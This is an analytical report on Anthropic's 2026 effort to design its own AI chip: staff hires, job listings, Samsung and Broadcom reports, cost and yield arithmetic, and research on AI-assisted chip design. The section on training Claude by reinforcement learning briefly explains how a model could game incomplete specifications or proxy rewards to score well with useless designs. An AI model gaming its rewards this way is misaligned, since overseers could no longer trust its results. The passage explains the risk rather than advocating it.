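Clive Chan announced on 6 June that he had left OpenAI and already started at Anthropic, according to Pulse 2.0's *Clive Chan Joins Anthropic After Helping Build Custom AI Chip Program*. He had joined OpenAI in January 2024 as the second hardware employee in its chip programme. According to his LinkedIn profile, cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*, he had previously spent about two and a half years at Tesla. His work there on a custom training chip included getting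 software frameworks to run on it and finding number formats that save energy.

The Decoder didn't treat the hire as proof that Anthropic would design a chip. Chan described his new job as "perplexity per picojoule", apparently meaning better text prediction for less energy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. An engineer could pursue that goal with a new chip or with better software for TPUs and GPUs. Two months later, The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* called the hire a signal that Anthropic was moving to active development, but by then Anthropic had confirmed its plans. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said what Chan works on.

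Better evidence of a change came at the start of July, when Liu reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had begun early-stage work on a chip and had held talks with Samsung. Some later articles, including SiliconANGLE's article and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Is Hiring Engineers to Build Its Own AI Chips* (2026), date this report to June. But Constantin covered it on 2 July, and SiliconANGLE's own link leads to an article from that day. The date matters a little because a report in early June would have meant that the chip work almost certainly started before Chan arrived. Since the report came out in July, he may have helped to start it.

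### The statement of 5 August

Anthropic confirmed the plan to Business Insider. The spokesperson said that designing the chip together with future models would let Claude run faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need", as quoted by The Next Web. Anthropic called its own chip "the latest step in our multi-chip approach", according to Fstoppers' *Anthropic Builds a Chip Team as AI Demand Surges*, and said that hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central. It had little choice but to say this, because it owes Amazon and Google minimum payments into the 2030s and needs their goodwill while chips are scarce.

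In its statement, Anthropic gave speed and efficiency as its motive, while Reuters again described the project as a response to the shortage of AI chips, without attributing this to Anthropic. In a job listing for a *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, the company called hardware one of its most direct levers on "capability, cost, and reliability". The words about scale may hint at supply, but Anthropic didn't mention a shortage in either the statement or the listing. Anthropic's explanation is also more convincing, because a new chip design doesn't add factory capacity.

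Reuters noted that Anthropic gave no timeline and didn't say whether it would manufacture the chips itself. The job listing shows that it won't, since the new manager will oversee an outside foundry and outside packaging and testing companies.

### Amir Salek

On Friday 21 August, Anthropic said it had hired Amir Salek, a co-founder of Google's TPU programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Salek ran Google's TPU business until 2022. Benzinga's *Google's Chip Veteran Just Joined Anthropic* (2026) adds that he had earlier built up Nvidia's work on systems-on-a-chip, which combine a processor with other components on one die, and joined Anthropic from the investment firm Cerberus.

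Both outlets credit him with the first seven generations of TPUs, and Benzinga cites his LinkedIn profile. Google announced what it calls its seventh-generation TPU in 2025, three years after he left. He may be counting designs that were still in development in 2022, or counting variants of one generation separately. Either way, few people have more experience of starting a chip programme inside a company that mainly writes software, as Anthropic is attempting to do. He also presumably knows Broadcom, Google's design partner, well from the customer's side.

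Salek joined Anthropic's compute team, which is responsible for the company's computing capacity as a whole, and reports to its head, James Bradbury. Bloomberg reasonably presented the hire as groundwork for Anthropic's own chips, but neither outlet reported that Salek leads the chip team. Anthropic doesn't seem to have named a leader for that team.

### What the job listings reveal

The listings contain much more detail than the statement. In the main one, which the venture capital firm Index Ventures carried on its jobs board in August, Anthropic (2026) sought engineers in eight specialities and described typical projects. The listing for a program manager, who will manage the schedule and the outside companies, gives some of the details missing from the main one.

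| Speciality | What the engineers do | Outside help that Anthropic mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front-end design | Write specifications and RTL code | A design partner receives finished versions on a fixed schedule |
| Pre-silicon verification | Check the design before manufacture | None specific |
| Physical design | Turn the logic into a layout | Design partners; Anthropic tries out layouts of critical blocks itself |
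| Design for test | Add circuits that let a machine test each finished chip | A partner takes over the testing |
| Analog and mixed-signal | Design circuits that handle continuous voltages, for example in fast links | Vendors license ready-made circuits |
| Technology and foundry | Choose a process node and work with the factory | A foundry |
| Design infrastructure | Set up and maintain the design software | None specific |
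| Packaging, signal and power integrity | Connect dies, memory and board with clean signals and steady power | Packaging and testing companies |

These specialities cover almost every step between the architecture and the finished package, but Anthropic seems to plan to share the work with outside companies, whereas Apple does most of it itself. Anthropic wants "a small number of people covering a large surface" and calls the programme "partner-heavy" by design. Every applicant also needs experience of reviewing outside companies' work, so a physical design engineer at Anthropic would probably spend more time checking a partner's layout than drawing one.

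Anthropic intends to make the design decisions itself. It wrote in the program manager listing that it had decided to take "design authority" over its hardware, as Google and Amazon have over theirs. The sample projects show how it would divide the work with other companies. An Anthropic engineer might write the specification for the circuits that do the arithmetic and defend the choice of number formats. Another might run quick trial layouts of an important block and report its real size, speed and power use to the architects. A partner would then finish the layout, and vendors would supply standard parts such as the circuits at each end of a data link.

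This is close to the usual split between an AI company and its design partner, with somewhat more checking by Anthropic. Other companies would still produce the future chip, so The Next Web goes too far in describing it as an option that Anthropic "controls entirely". Anthropic also left room to change the split, as it prefers applicants who have worked on both partner-executed and fully in-house programmes and have a view on the trade-offs.

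The eight specialities don't include architecture. Anthropic expects the new engineers to contribute to it from their own fields, so the company may already have architects or may be recruiting them separately. Anthropic also mentions an existing hardware systems team, which will help get the first chips running, and its kernel and inference teams, so the chip team doesn't have to build everything around the chip from scratch.

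**Experience.** Anthropic asks for "someone who has shipped silicon", and applicants must have contributed personally to a chip that went through tape-out and reached customers. The program manager must have taken at least one chip into production and be able to explain where the schedule slipped. A large chip company can train beginners because it has experienced people to catch their mistakes, but Anthropic has hardly any. Anthropic also expects applicants to have used AI coding tools in their own work, and has a separate listing for training Claude on chip verification.

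**Pay.** The engineers' salary range is $320,000 to $485,000, and the program manager's is $365,000 to $435,000. The middle of the engineers' range is $402,500, so 15 people at that salary would cost

$$15 \times 402{,}500 \approx \$6.0\ \text{million a year}$$

That is a little over 1% of the half billion dollars it can cost to design an advanced chip. Shares and other benefits would raise the sum, but even at three times the salary, the team would cost less than 4% of the half billion a year. If the half-billion figure is roughly right for Anthropic, most of the money will go to partners, vendors, the foundry and people it hasn't hired yet.

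### A team of fifteen

The figure of 15 comes from The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*, published in early November. EconoTimes and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) repeated it. There don't seem to be any newer reports on the team's size.

Fifteen people across eight specialities is fewer than two for each, which fits a team that mainly directs partners. The Information reported that the team already uses Claude to speed up its work.

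OpenAI is the best comparison because it also started late, worked with a design partner and employed Chan. Its programme had two hardware employees in January 2024, about 20 chip engineers that October and 40 people in February 2025. OpenAI presented its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. Anthropic reached 15 people about five months after Chan arrived, so it has been hiring at a similar pace or slightly faster.

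OpenAI presented a chip 29 months after Chan arrived. The same interval at Anthropic would end in November 2028, within the range of early 2028 to summer 2029 that ordinary development times suggest. This is a very rough guide because it rests on one company and one engineer's career. Anthropic could be faster, because OpenAI spent only nine of those months designing Jalapeño and AI tools have improved since. It could be slower if memory or foundry capacity is harder to get.

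Comparisons with larger companies are less useful. Apple's thousands of chip designers work on many products, and Google and Amazon keep releasing new generations of AI chips. Headcounts also leave out the partner's engineers, who may well outnumber the customer's. Anthropic's 15 may not include Salek, and probably doesn't include the kernel engineers who will write software for the chip.

24/7 Wall St. also wrote that Anthropic "has not announced a formal chip program publicly". This is wrong, or at best misleading, because Anthropic had confirmed the effort in August and was openly recruiting for it. The writer may have meant that Anthropic had not presented a chip, which would have been correct. The article was a short summary of a post on X that summarized The Information's report.

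### How the April report has held up

| What Reuters reported in April | Where it stands in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is exploring its own chips | Confirmed by Anthropic's statement in August |
| It may still only buy chips | Overtaken, since Anthropic has decided to design one |
| It has no committed design | Probably true in April; whether it has one now is unknown |
| It has no dedicated team | Probably true in April, overtaken by August |
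| It is responding to a shortage | Not confirmed as Anthropic's motive |
| An advanced chip can cost half a billion dollars to design | Untested |

The listings are the best evidence so far for the two claims that Reuters had from a single source. Anthropic told applicants for the program manager's job that "there is no process to inherit" and said it was only now building the silicon team. It also wanted engineers to write specifications while the architecture was still taking shape, and to help choose the manufacturing technology and the licensed parts. Since Anthropic still had these choices to make in August, it had very probably not committed to a design in April.

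Reuters' claim holds unless Anthropic had gone much further by April than its later recruiting suggests. The job listings may not show when the work began, because they describe work that takes years and recruiters like to promise a fresh start. Anthropic may already have had a small group and a draft architecture in the spring. But a draft isn't a commitment, and Reuters' source could easily have missed a few people working on one or not counted them as a dedicated team.

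The claim that Anthropic might only buy chips was true when it was made but is now out of date. Anthropic could still cancel the project. With 15 people and perhaps no signed order at a foundry, it would lose little by doing so, and its contracts for other chips would continue. Cancelling will become much more expensive once Anthropic has paid for masks and memory.

Reuters repeated its April cost estimate in August, again citing industry sources. Anthropic has not published a budget or specification for the chip, named a foundry or design partner, or given a date for the first chip.

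## What is known about the chip and who would make it?

Anthropic has not named a foundry or design partner or published a specification, so every public detail about the chip comes from unnamed sources or inference. Sourcing has become weaker as the claims have become more detailed.

| When (2026) | Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Samsung may make processors for Anthropic | Two words in Anthropic's funding announcement |
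| 2 July | Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung | Three people with direct knowledge of the project |
| 3 July | Anthropic is considering Samsung's 2 nm process and talking to several design firms | A Korean news agency |
| 14 July | Samsung has won the order | One unnamed insider |
| Early October | Broadcom is designing the chip, with a full specification and a first run of about 200,000 | An unidentified "latest report" |

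### The talks with Samsung

The July report of talks is the best supported. Liu's three sources described Samsung only as a potential manufacturing partner. According to Constantin, Anthropic had not decided on the chip's purpose, performance or place in a server, and could still drop the project.

A day later, the news agency Yonhap reported that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2 nm process and advanced packaging, according to TrendForce's *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes Custom AI Chip* (2026). Yonhap also reported that Anthropic was talking to several chip design companies and had not started detailed design. If Yonhap was right, Anthropic had not yet chosen Broadcom or anyone else as its design partner.

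Anthropic didn't deny any of this, but told TechCrunch it had nothing to add on the Samsung discussions. It also declined to comment on a chip roadmap of its own, according to The Decoder. Neither Samsung nor Anthropic had made an official statement about the report, according to *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의* (박, 2026).

### Did Samsung win the order?

Speculation about Samsung had begun in May, when Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took part in Anthropic's funding round. Anthropic wrote that the three companies' technology was important to the world's supply of memory, storage and "logic chips" (processors). Samsung is the only one of the three with a foundry. From this, Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders* concluded that Samsung was highly likely to make Anthropic's chips.

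Two words are weak evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic was describing what the three companies supply to the world, and didn't say it would buy processors from any of them. Wccftech, a hardware news site, called the comment tenuous at the time and noted that the chip designer MediaTek had just denied a very similar rumour.

In mid-July the Korean publication NewsWorks went further and reported that Samsung had secured the order. According to *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026), NewsWorks cited one insider who said that Samsung's foundry division had decided to produce Anthropic's chips. It also cited other industry sources who repeated the argument from May that Samsung was likely to win the order because it was the only infrastructure partner with a foundry.

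The insider may have known about a real decision. But less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic reportedly had no detailed design, and a foundry can't schedule production of a chip without one. It can agree in principle to take the customer or reserve some capacity, and "decided to produce" could describe that too. Some later reports didn't make this distinction. 钟 (2026), in *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺*, stated in the headline that Samsung had won the order, while TechNews' *台積電產能滿載效應浮現，三星傳搶下 Anthropic AI 晶片代工* (2026) reported it as a rumour.

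The October reports are also evidence against a firm order in July. According to the text in Design & Reuse, Samsung was possibly "on the verge of securing" a deal, three months after the supposed order.

### Where the October figures come from

The specification reached several trade sites within a few days. Anthropic's chip would use SF2, Samsung's 2 nm process, and Broadcom would handle the design. It would do about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, draw 1,300 watts and have 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, a generation of high-bandwidth memory already in wide use. Samsung would make about 200,000 chips at first.

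Design & Reuse took its text from another hardware site, TechPowerUp, which credited the figures to "the latest report" without saying whose. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) had the same figures on 8 October, four days before Design & Reuse, and named no source. It added that the chip would be made in South Korea using I-Cube, Samsung's method of placing memory beside a processor. DonanımHaber's *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir* gave the same figures for performance, power and memory. The figures could not be traced any further. The sites are probably repeating one report, so their agreement doesn't make it more reliable.

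The figures are plausible enough to have come from an engineer, but anyone who follows AI chips could also have invented them. The two memory sizes, for example, fit a single package design, because eight stacks of 24 gigabytes make 192 and eight stacks of 36 make 288, but Nvidia has also sold GPUs with both amounts.

Broadcom's role is just as uncertain, although it would be a natural choice because it is already the design partner for Google's TPUs and OpenAI's chip. Analysts at the bank Mizuho cited by Tom's Hardware estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, whichever chip Anthropic uses.

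Broadcom and Samsung also announced a partnership on 25 July covering memory, chip manufacture and packaging, which they expect to exceed $200 billion by 2030, according to Yang in *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, as shown by the press release in StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* (2026), although Fortune (2026) called it a contract that Samsung had won. Such memorandums usually set out intentions and don't oblige anyone to buy. Yang mentions communications chips that Samsung will make for Broadcom, and Leong (2026), in *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips*, also includes custom chips.

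Yang doesn't mention Anthropic. The partnership makes it more plausible that Broadcom would design a chip for Samsung to make, but it also made that combination easy to guess by October.

Anthropic confirmed in August that it is designing its own chips, and The Information has reported the same. None of the three companies seems to have confirmed or denied the October figures, but their silence isn't evidence either way. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had good reason to say little outside its prospectus, and suppliers rarely discuss a customer's unannounced product. The talks with Samsung very probably took place. Broadcom's involvement is a reasonable guess, and the specification is a rumour that may describe a real draft.

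### What the figures would mean

If the figures are right, the first run would be small next to Anthropic's other compute. At full power, the chips would draw

$$200{,}000 \times 1{,}300\ \text{W} = 260\ \text{megawatts}$$

That is about 7% of the 3.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's second TPU deal. This slightly understates the new chip's share, because the chips' own power leaves out cooling, networking and the ordinary processors that manage them. If these added 50% (an invented figure), the total would be 390 megawatts, or 11%.

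TechPowerUp infers from the low volume that Anthropic is probably testing whether the project is viable, since custom-chip projects usually run to millions of chips. Making 200,000 chips for such a test would cost $1.3 billion if each cost as much to make as Nvidia's B200, about $6,400 by Epoch AI's estimate. That is more than twice the usual $500 million estimate for designing a chip. A run of that size would also recover the design cost if each chip saved $2,500 compared with a bought one.

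At Epoch AI's estimate of $2,900 for 192 gigabytes of memory, the larger version would need another $1,450 of memory per chip, or $290 million for the whole run. Memory prices have risen since that estimate.

Here is how the reported chip compares with three already in use. The TPU and Trainium figures are Google's and Amazon's own ratings, rounded.

| | Reported Anthropic chip | Seventh-generation TPU | Trainium3 | Nvidia B200 |
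| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit operations per second | 4,000 trillion | 4,600 trillion | 2,500 trillion | about 4,500 trillion |
| Memory | 192 or 288 GB | 192 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB |
| Maximum power | 1,300 W | not published | not published | 1,000 W |

The B200's memory and power are from youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, which gives 9,000 trillion operations a second. That figure counts a mode in which the chip skips half of the numbers in a matrix because they are zero, so the table uses half of it, 4,500 trillion. The blog's 3,900 trillion for the older H100 is inflated in the same way, since the H100 does 990 trillion ordinary 16-bit operations a second and about twice as many with 8 bits.

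On these numbers, Anthropic's chip would resemble chips the company could already rent in 2025. It would do about 3.1 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 4.5 trillion for the B200, even though Samsung's 2 nm process is newer than the 4 nm process TSMC uses for the B200. A newer process should normally make a chip more efficient.

The designers may have given up some arithmetic performance for other things, as they should for a decode chip, and much of the 1,300 watts may go to memory and links. But a decode chip needs fast memory above all, and HBM3E will be old by 2028. The B200 reads its HBM3E at 8 terabytes a second, while Nvidia's newer Rubin reads its memory at 19 or more. According to Leong, Samsung and Broadcom's partnership covers the later generations, HBM4 and HBM4E.

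Anthropic could have chosen older memory because it is easier to get, or a modest design because its first chip mainly has to work. If neither reason applies, the specification makes little sense for a chip that will compete with 2028's TPUs, which is another reason to doubt it.

### Is it for training or inference?

Anthropic hasn't said whether the chip would be for training or inference. In July it had not settled which workloads the chip would run, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks with Samsung to manufacture custom AI chip* (2026). By August, Martindale (2026) was calling it an inference chip in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*. Anthropic's August statement, as other outlets quoted it, was about running Claude faster and more efficiently for customers, which suggests inference but doesn't rule out training.

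The October reports rate the chip in INT8, or 8-bit whole numbers, which suit inference much better than training. Even if the figure is genuine, it is weak evidence that the chip is meant for inference, because chips that can train models often have an INT8 rating too.

Inference is still the better guess for the chip's purpose, because it is an easier job than training and both Google and OpenAI started with it. An inference chip could also do some of the work in training, because modern training methods use inference to produce large numbers of answers, and the model then learns from the good ones.

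### Why Samsung and not TSMC?

TSMC is the safer manufacturer because it already makes the main processors for all four kinds of chip that Anthropic uses. But industry analysts cited by 钟 say customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity until 2028 or 2029, which is when Anthropic would need it. Analysts cited by TechNews see the talks with Samsung as a sign that AI companies are looking for a second supplier.

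TSMC would have little reason to delay a larger customer for a newcomer, while Samsung has much to gain from a well-known AI company. Samsung's foundry business was losing money in July, and NewsWorks' source expected the Anthropic order to help return it to growth. Samsung may therefore offer Anthropic better prices and more engineering help.

The main risk is Samsung's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. techsoda's *Anthropic Explores Custom 2nm AI Chip with Samsung* points out that Samsung struggled with yields when it introduced earlier leading-edge processes. TweakTown's *NVIDIA could have 2nm AI GPUs fabbed at Samsung Foundry* put the 2 nm yield at just over 40%, apparently as of 2025. Yields have since improved, according to a Wccftech headline that gives no figure.

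Suppose that each of Anthropic's chips contains two dies of the B200's size, so that 64 dies fit on a wafer. The first run would then need about 10,400 wafers at a yield of 60%, but 15,600 at 40%:

$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 2}{64 \times 0.6} \approx 10{,}400 \qquad \frac{200{,}000 \times 2}{64 \times 0.4} = 15{,}625$$

At IBS's estimate of $30,000 per 2 nm wafer, the difference is about $156 million. Anthropic would bear this cost if it paid by the wafer, and Samsung would if Anthropic paid only for working chips. Nobody has reported which arrangement they would use.

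A yield figure also means little without the size of the die. If defects fall on the wafer at random and 80% of small phone chips work, only 17% of dies with eight times the area will work (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Designers of AI chips reduce the loss by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones, and a good partner would help with this. Because a design is specific to one foundry's process, Anthropic couldn't simply move to TSMC if Samsung's yields were too low.

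Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract with the carmaker Tesla, Yang reports. In July, a senior Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that Tesla's AI5 chip had reached tape-out and that Samsung would make it on the 2 nm process in Taylor, Texas. This will be a useful test for Anthropic, because AI5 chips should be back from the factory well before Anthropic has to pay for its own masks.

The rest of the customer list is less certain. 钟 reports that Samsung makes inference chips for Groq, is in contact with Meta about manufacturing and has nearly 50 trillion won (roughly $35 billion) of 2 nm orders. Those orders supposedly include Anthropic's chip and Google's TPUs, but according to the same article, Google is still considering whether to use Samsung. Some of the orders therefore seem to be ones Samsung only hopes to get.

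Samsung's biggest advantage may be that it makes both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and processors, and can package them together. It can choose which customers get its scarce memory, and it already seems to be using that as leverage. In October, Design & Reuse listed a report that AMD's chief executive had visited Samsung for HBM and that Samsung wanted foundry orders in return. If Samsung made Anthropic the same offer, Anthropic might accept a weaker manufacturing process in exchange for a reliable supply of memory.

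This arrangement would also concentrate risk, because Anthropic would depend on a single company, one of its investors, for the processor, the memory and the packaging. A delay in any of the three could hold up the whole chip.

### When could Anthropic use it?

The October reports give no date, so any estimate has to be based on the usual stages of chip development. Anthropic had reportedly not begun detailed design in early July, and in August it was still recruiting people to help choose the manufacturing technology, so October is a fairly optimistic starting point for the estimate.

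| Stage | Fast case | More usual case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed design begins | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Tape-out | July 2027 (9 months) | October 2027 (12 months) |
| First samples | January 2028 (6 months) | April 2028 (6 months) |
| Testing finished | April 2028 (3 months) | July 2028 (3 months) |
| Corrected version arrives | not needed | January 2029 (6 months) |
| Claude runs on the chip for customers | April 2028 | April 2029 (3 months) |

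The fast case assumes that Anthropic matches the nine months OpenAI and Broadcom needed to design Jalapeño, and that the first version works. It also leaves only three months to test the chip and prepare the racks and software, while Meta took almost nine months to get its second chip from first silicon to production. So spring 2028 is about the earliest plausible date, and 2029 is more likely.

Samsung's factories are unlikely to delay the chip. The July reports pointed to the plant in Taylor, which analysts expect to start mass production in 2027, although HardverFokusz.hu reported that the chip would be made in South Korea. Even if Taylor opened six months late, Anthropic would probably not yet have a finished design ready for volume production there.

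## How much of the design work can Claude do?

Anthropic hopes Claude can shorten the first part of this timetable, the months before tape-out. In early November, The Information reported that the company had promoted Claude's chip design skills to prospective investors. Anthropic's engineers found that the work could take less time with Claude than traditional methods are estimated to take at Nvidia and AMD, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计*.

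There doesn't seem to be a public figure for the time saved. EconoTimes points out that the comparison rests on estimates of how Nvidia and AMD work, not on measured times from similar projects. Anthropic also made the comparison while it was selling shares, when it had good reason to choose a flattering one. Its engineers have all shipped chips before, so they probably have a fair idea of how long such work takes elsewhere, but they can't know yet how long their own chip will take.

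The comparison with AMD may also go out of date quickly. In July, AMD announced that it would adopt Claude across its engineering and product development teams. If Claude saves a lot of time, AMD will get some of the same benefit.

Anthropic was more cautious when it advertised for chip engineers in August. It wanted them to use AI on "the code-like parts" of their fields and to find out "what Claude can genuinely accelerate". In one sample project, an engineer would have Claude review hardware code, sort gaps in the tests or check specifications for contradictions, and then report honestly on what it did and didn't do. Anthropic apparently didn't know in August how much Claude could help, and the team had only three months to find out before the investors heard about it.

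### Training Claude on chip design

Anthropic is also trying to make Claude better at chip design. On 13 July it advertised for a research engineer to train its models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The advertisement, *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), describes the job as building automatically scored practice tasks for writing hardware code, verifying it and improving the physical layout.

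Anthropic preferred candidates who had taken chips through tape-out themselves, but didn't require it. The job pays $500,000 to $850,000, well above the range for the engineers who will design Anthropic's chip. It is on the team that trains Claude to write code, and Anthropic advertised it three weeks before confirming its own chip. Anthropic may therefore want a model that is good at chip design mainly for its customers, who now include AMD.

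### What formal verification proves

Formal verification, one of the subjects Claude is to practise, means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Simulating every possible case instead would be impractical for most circuits. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years.

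A small example shows how a proof avoids this. Two parts of a chip, A and B, share one memory, and a circuit decides which of them may use it. The specification says that it must never admit both at once. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ mean that A and B are asking for access, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ that the circuit grants it. The design gives A priority:

$$g_A = r_A \qquad g_B = r_B \ \text{and not}\ r_A$$

The circuit could admit both only if $r_A$ were true and false at the same time. That is impossible, so the rule holds in every case, and engineers don't have to run any of them. For real circuits, software looks for this kind of contradiction among millions of logical conditions. If it finds a case that breaks the rule instead, it shows the engineers that case. On large designs it may run out of time or memory before it finds an answer, so Anthropic wants engineers to decide where formal verification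 is worth the effort and where to simulate.

The division bug in Intel's Pentium processor is the classic example of what simulation can miss. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that the chip sometimes divided incorrectly, because a few entries were missing from a table inside it. About one in nine billion random divisions went wrong. Intel took a $475 million charge to replace the processors, and later used formal proofs to check its arithmetic circuits.

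Proofs make a good training signal because a computer can check them without a human judge, and a persuasive but wrong answer gets no reward. The model can still cheat if the specification is incomplete. A circuit that never grants anyone access obeys the rule above, so a model could get full reward for a useless design. The engineers would have to add a second rule that every request eventually succeeds. The priority circuit above would then fail, because A could keep B waiting forever.

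Layout is harder to score because the design software is slow. Suppose training takes 100,000 attempts and a full layout run takes six hours. With 1,000 copies of the software running at once, the scoring would take 25 days. Replacing the full run with a rough one-minute estimate would cut that to less than two hours. Anthropic mentions the slow tools and these substitute scores, which it calls "proxy rewards". A model could learn to produce layouts that score well on the estimate but badly in the full run.

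### Writing hardware code

Most published tests of AI on chip design concern RTL code. Language models are trained on far less RTL than ordinary software code, because chip companies keep their RTL secret.

In *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia collected 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. The best models of the time solved at most 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. Half a year later, *ChipBench* (2026) tested models on 44 realistic modules, many of them built from smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 31%, although the best models were already scoring over 95% on older, simpler tests.

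Opus 4.5 is a year old, and Anthropic has released several much stronger models since, so 31% is too low an estimate for Claude today. A single attempt also doesn't fairly reflect how an engineer would use Claude, because an AI agent can run a simulator, read the error and try again, as a human would.

Agents that do this have produced much more impressive results. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on AI that designs hardware and software together, cites two from a company called Verkor. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor runs at 1.5 gigahertz on paper and performs about as well as a cheap laptop from 2011. In May 2026, a second version of the agent built an inference accelerator in 80 hours, using Google's method for compressing the KV cache.

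Both designs are far smaller than a leading AI chip. The processor's layout also can't be manufactured, because it uses a design kit made for universities that doesn't correspond to any real factory's process. But the difference in difficulty is smaller than the difference in size, because much of an AI chip consists of copies of the same multiplier and memory blocks. An agent that can design one such block well can do a useful part of the job.

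In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found and removed unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for the TPU, Google's AI chip. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and planned to use the change in an upcoming chip. The gain was small, and Google noted that its ordinary design software would have made the same saving at a later stage.

### Verification

Verification takes about half of a chip project's time, so Claude could save the most time there, but the evidence that it can do this work is mixed. Pinckney and colleagues found verification tasks particularly difficult for AI agents. In *ChipBench*, AI models also had to write reference models, which are separate programs that calculate what a circuit should output so that engineers can check the design against them. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only about 13% of the time when writing them in Python.

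A system described in *From Concept to Practice* (2025) did better by working in a loop. It writes tests in the industry's standard format, measures which parts of the design they exercise, then writes more tests for the rest. On average, its tests reached just under 90% of the code and of the listed functions, and it set them up to 38 times as fast as experienced engineers. The designs were small, with at most about 1,600 lines of code. The remaining 10% is also likely to contain the rarest situations, where bugs go undetected.

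If Claude writes both the design and the tests, it may misread the specification the same way both times, and the tests will then pass even though the chip is wrong. Human teams reduce this risk by having different people do the two jobs. Anthropic could use separate copies of Claude that don't see each other's work, but copies of one model probably share more misunderstandings than two engineers do.

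Passing work from one stage to the next also creates risks, and *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) surveys the research with a focus on them. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) describes a shift from models that write code to models that direct the other design tools. Such a model could at least keep track of the unwritten assumptions that connect the stages. Cadence, which makes chip design software, is pursuing the same idea and began selling an agent for design and verification in February 2026.

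### Layout

AI has a longer history in layout. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. They had used reinforcement learning to train a model to place a chip's large blocks one at a time, scoring it on estimates of wire length and crowding. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those that took human experts months.

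In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that an older technique and a commercial tool generally did as well or better. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the rebuilt version had not first been trained on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. In September 2024, after an investigation, Nature removed its warning note from Google's original paper.

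The dispute hasn't been settled, because outsiders can't run the method on Google's own chips. Google has used it, under the name AlphaChip, for three generations of TPU. In the latest, it placed 25 blocks, and Google says their wires were 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. That is good evidence that the method is useful to Google, but not that it beats the best commercial software. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate chip design.

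In layout, language models mostly choose the many settings of existing software, which does the placing and wiring. *ORFS-agent* (2025) compared a language model with a standard statistical method for choosing these settings. The model's choices improved wire length and clock speed by over 13%, with 40% fewer trial runs. The tests used open-source tools and fairly small circuits, so there would be less room to improve on the work of a skilled engineer using commercial software.

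Researchers have tested AI models on chip layout much less than on code. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), a set of 353 tasks in which AI agents work with layout software, describes itself as the first comprehensive test of its kind and calls the field "underexplored". Chip factories keep their design rules confidential, so a model can't learn a new manufacturing process from public text.

### Low-level software

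Claude's strongest results are in the software that a new chip needs. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, took about three days to prepare AMD's MI355X GPU to process prompts for one model, when such work had previously taken up to 12 months (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Claude wrote almost all of the kernels without human help.

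SemiAnalysis reported in July that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware. The two accounts may describe the same work.

The ratio of twelve months to three days, over a hundred, probably overstates how much faster Claude is than engineers. Twelve months is the longest that such work used to take, and the three days covered only the prompt phase of one model. Even a tenfold speedup would matter a great deal to a company about to add a fifth kind of chip. Kernels are a favourable case, because Claude can run each one, compare its output with a known correct result and measure its speed within minutes.

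AMD's chip was easier to program in one respect than Anthropic's own will be, because Claude had plenty of examples to work from. SemiAnalysis notes that AMD publishes its compiler and most of its kernels, whereas a chip that nobody has built has no existing code. *AccelOpt* (2025) gives some idea of how well AI can program less familiar hardware. Its agents used notes on what had worked before to improve a set of kernels for Amazon's Trainium2 from 45% of the chip's maximum speed to 59%. Anthropic could use an emulator to begin this work before its chip exists, and could change the design if Claude found a feature hard to program.

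### Are fifteen people enough?

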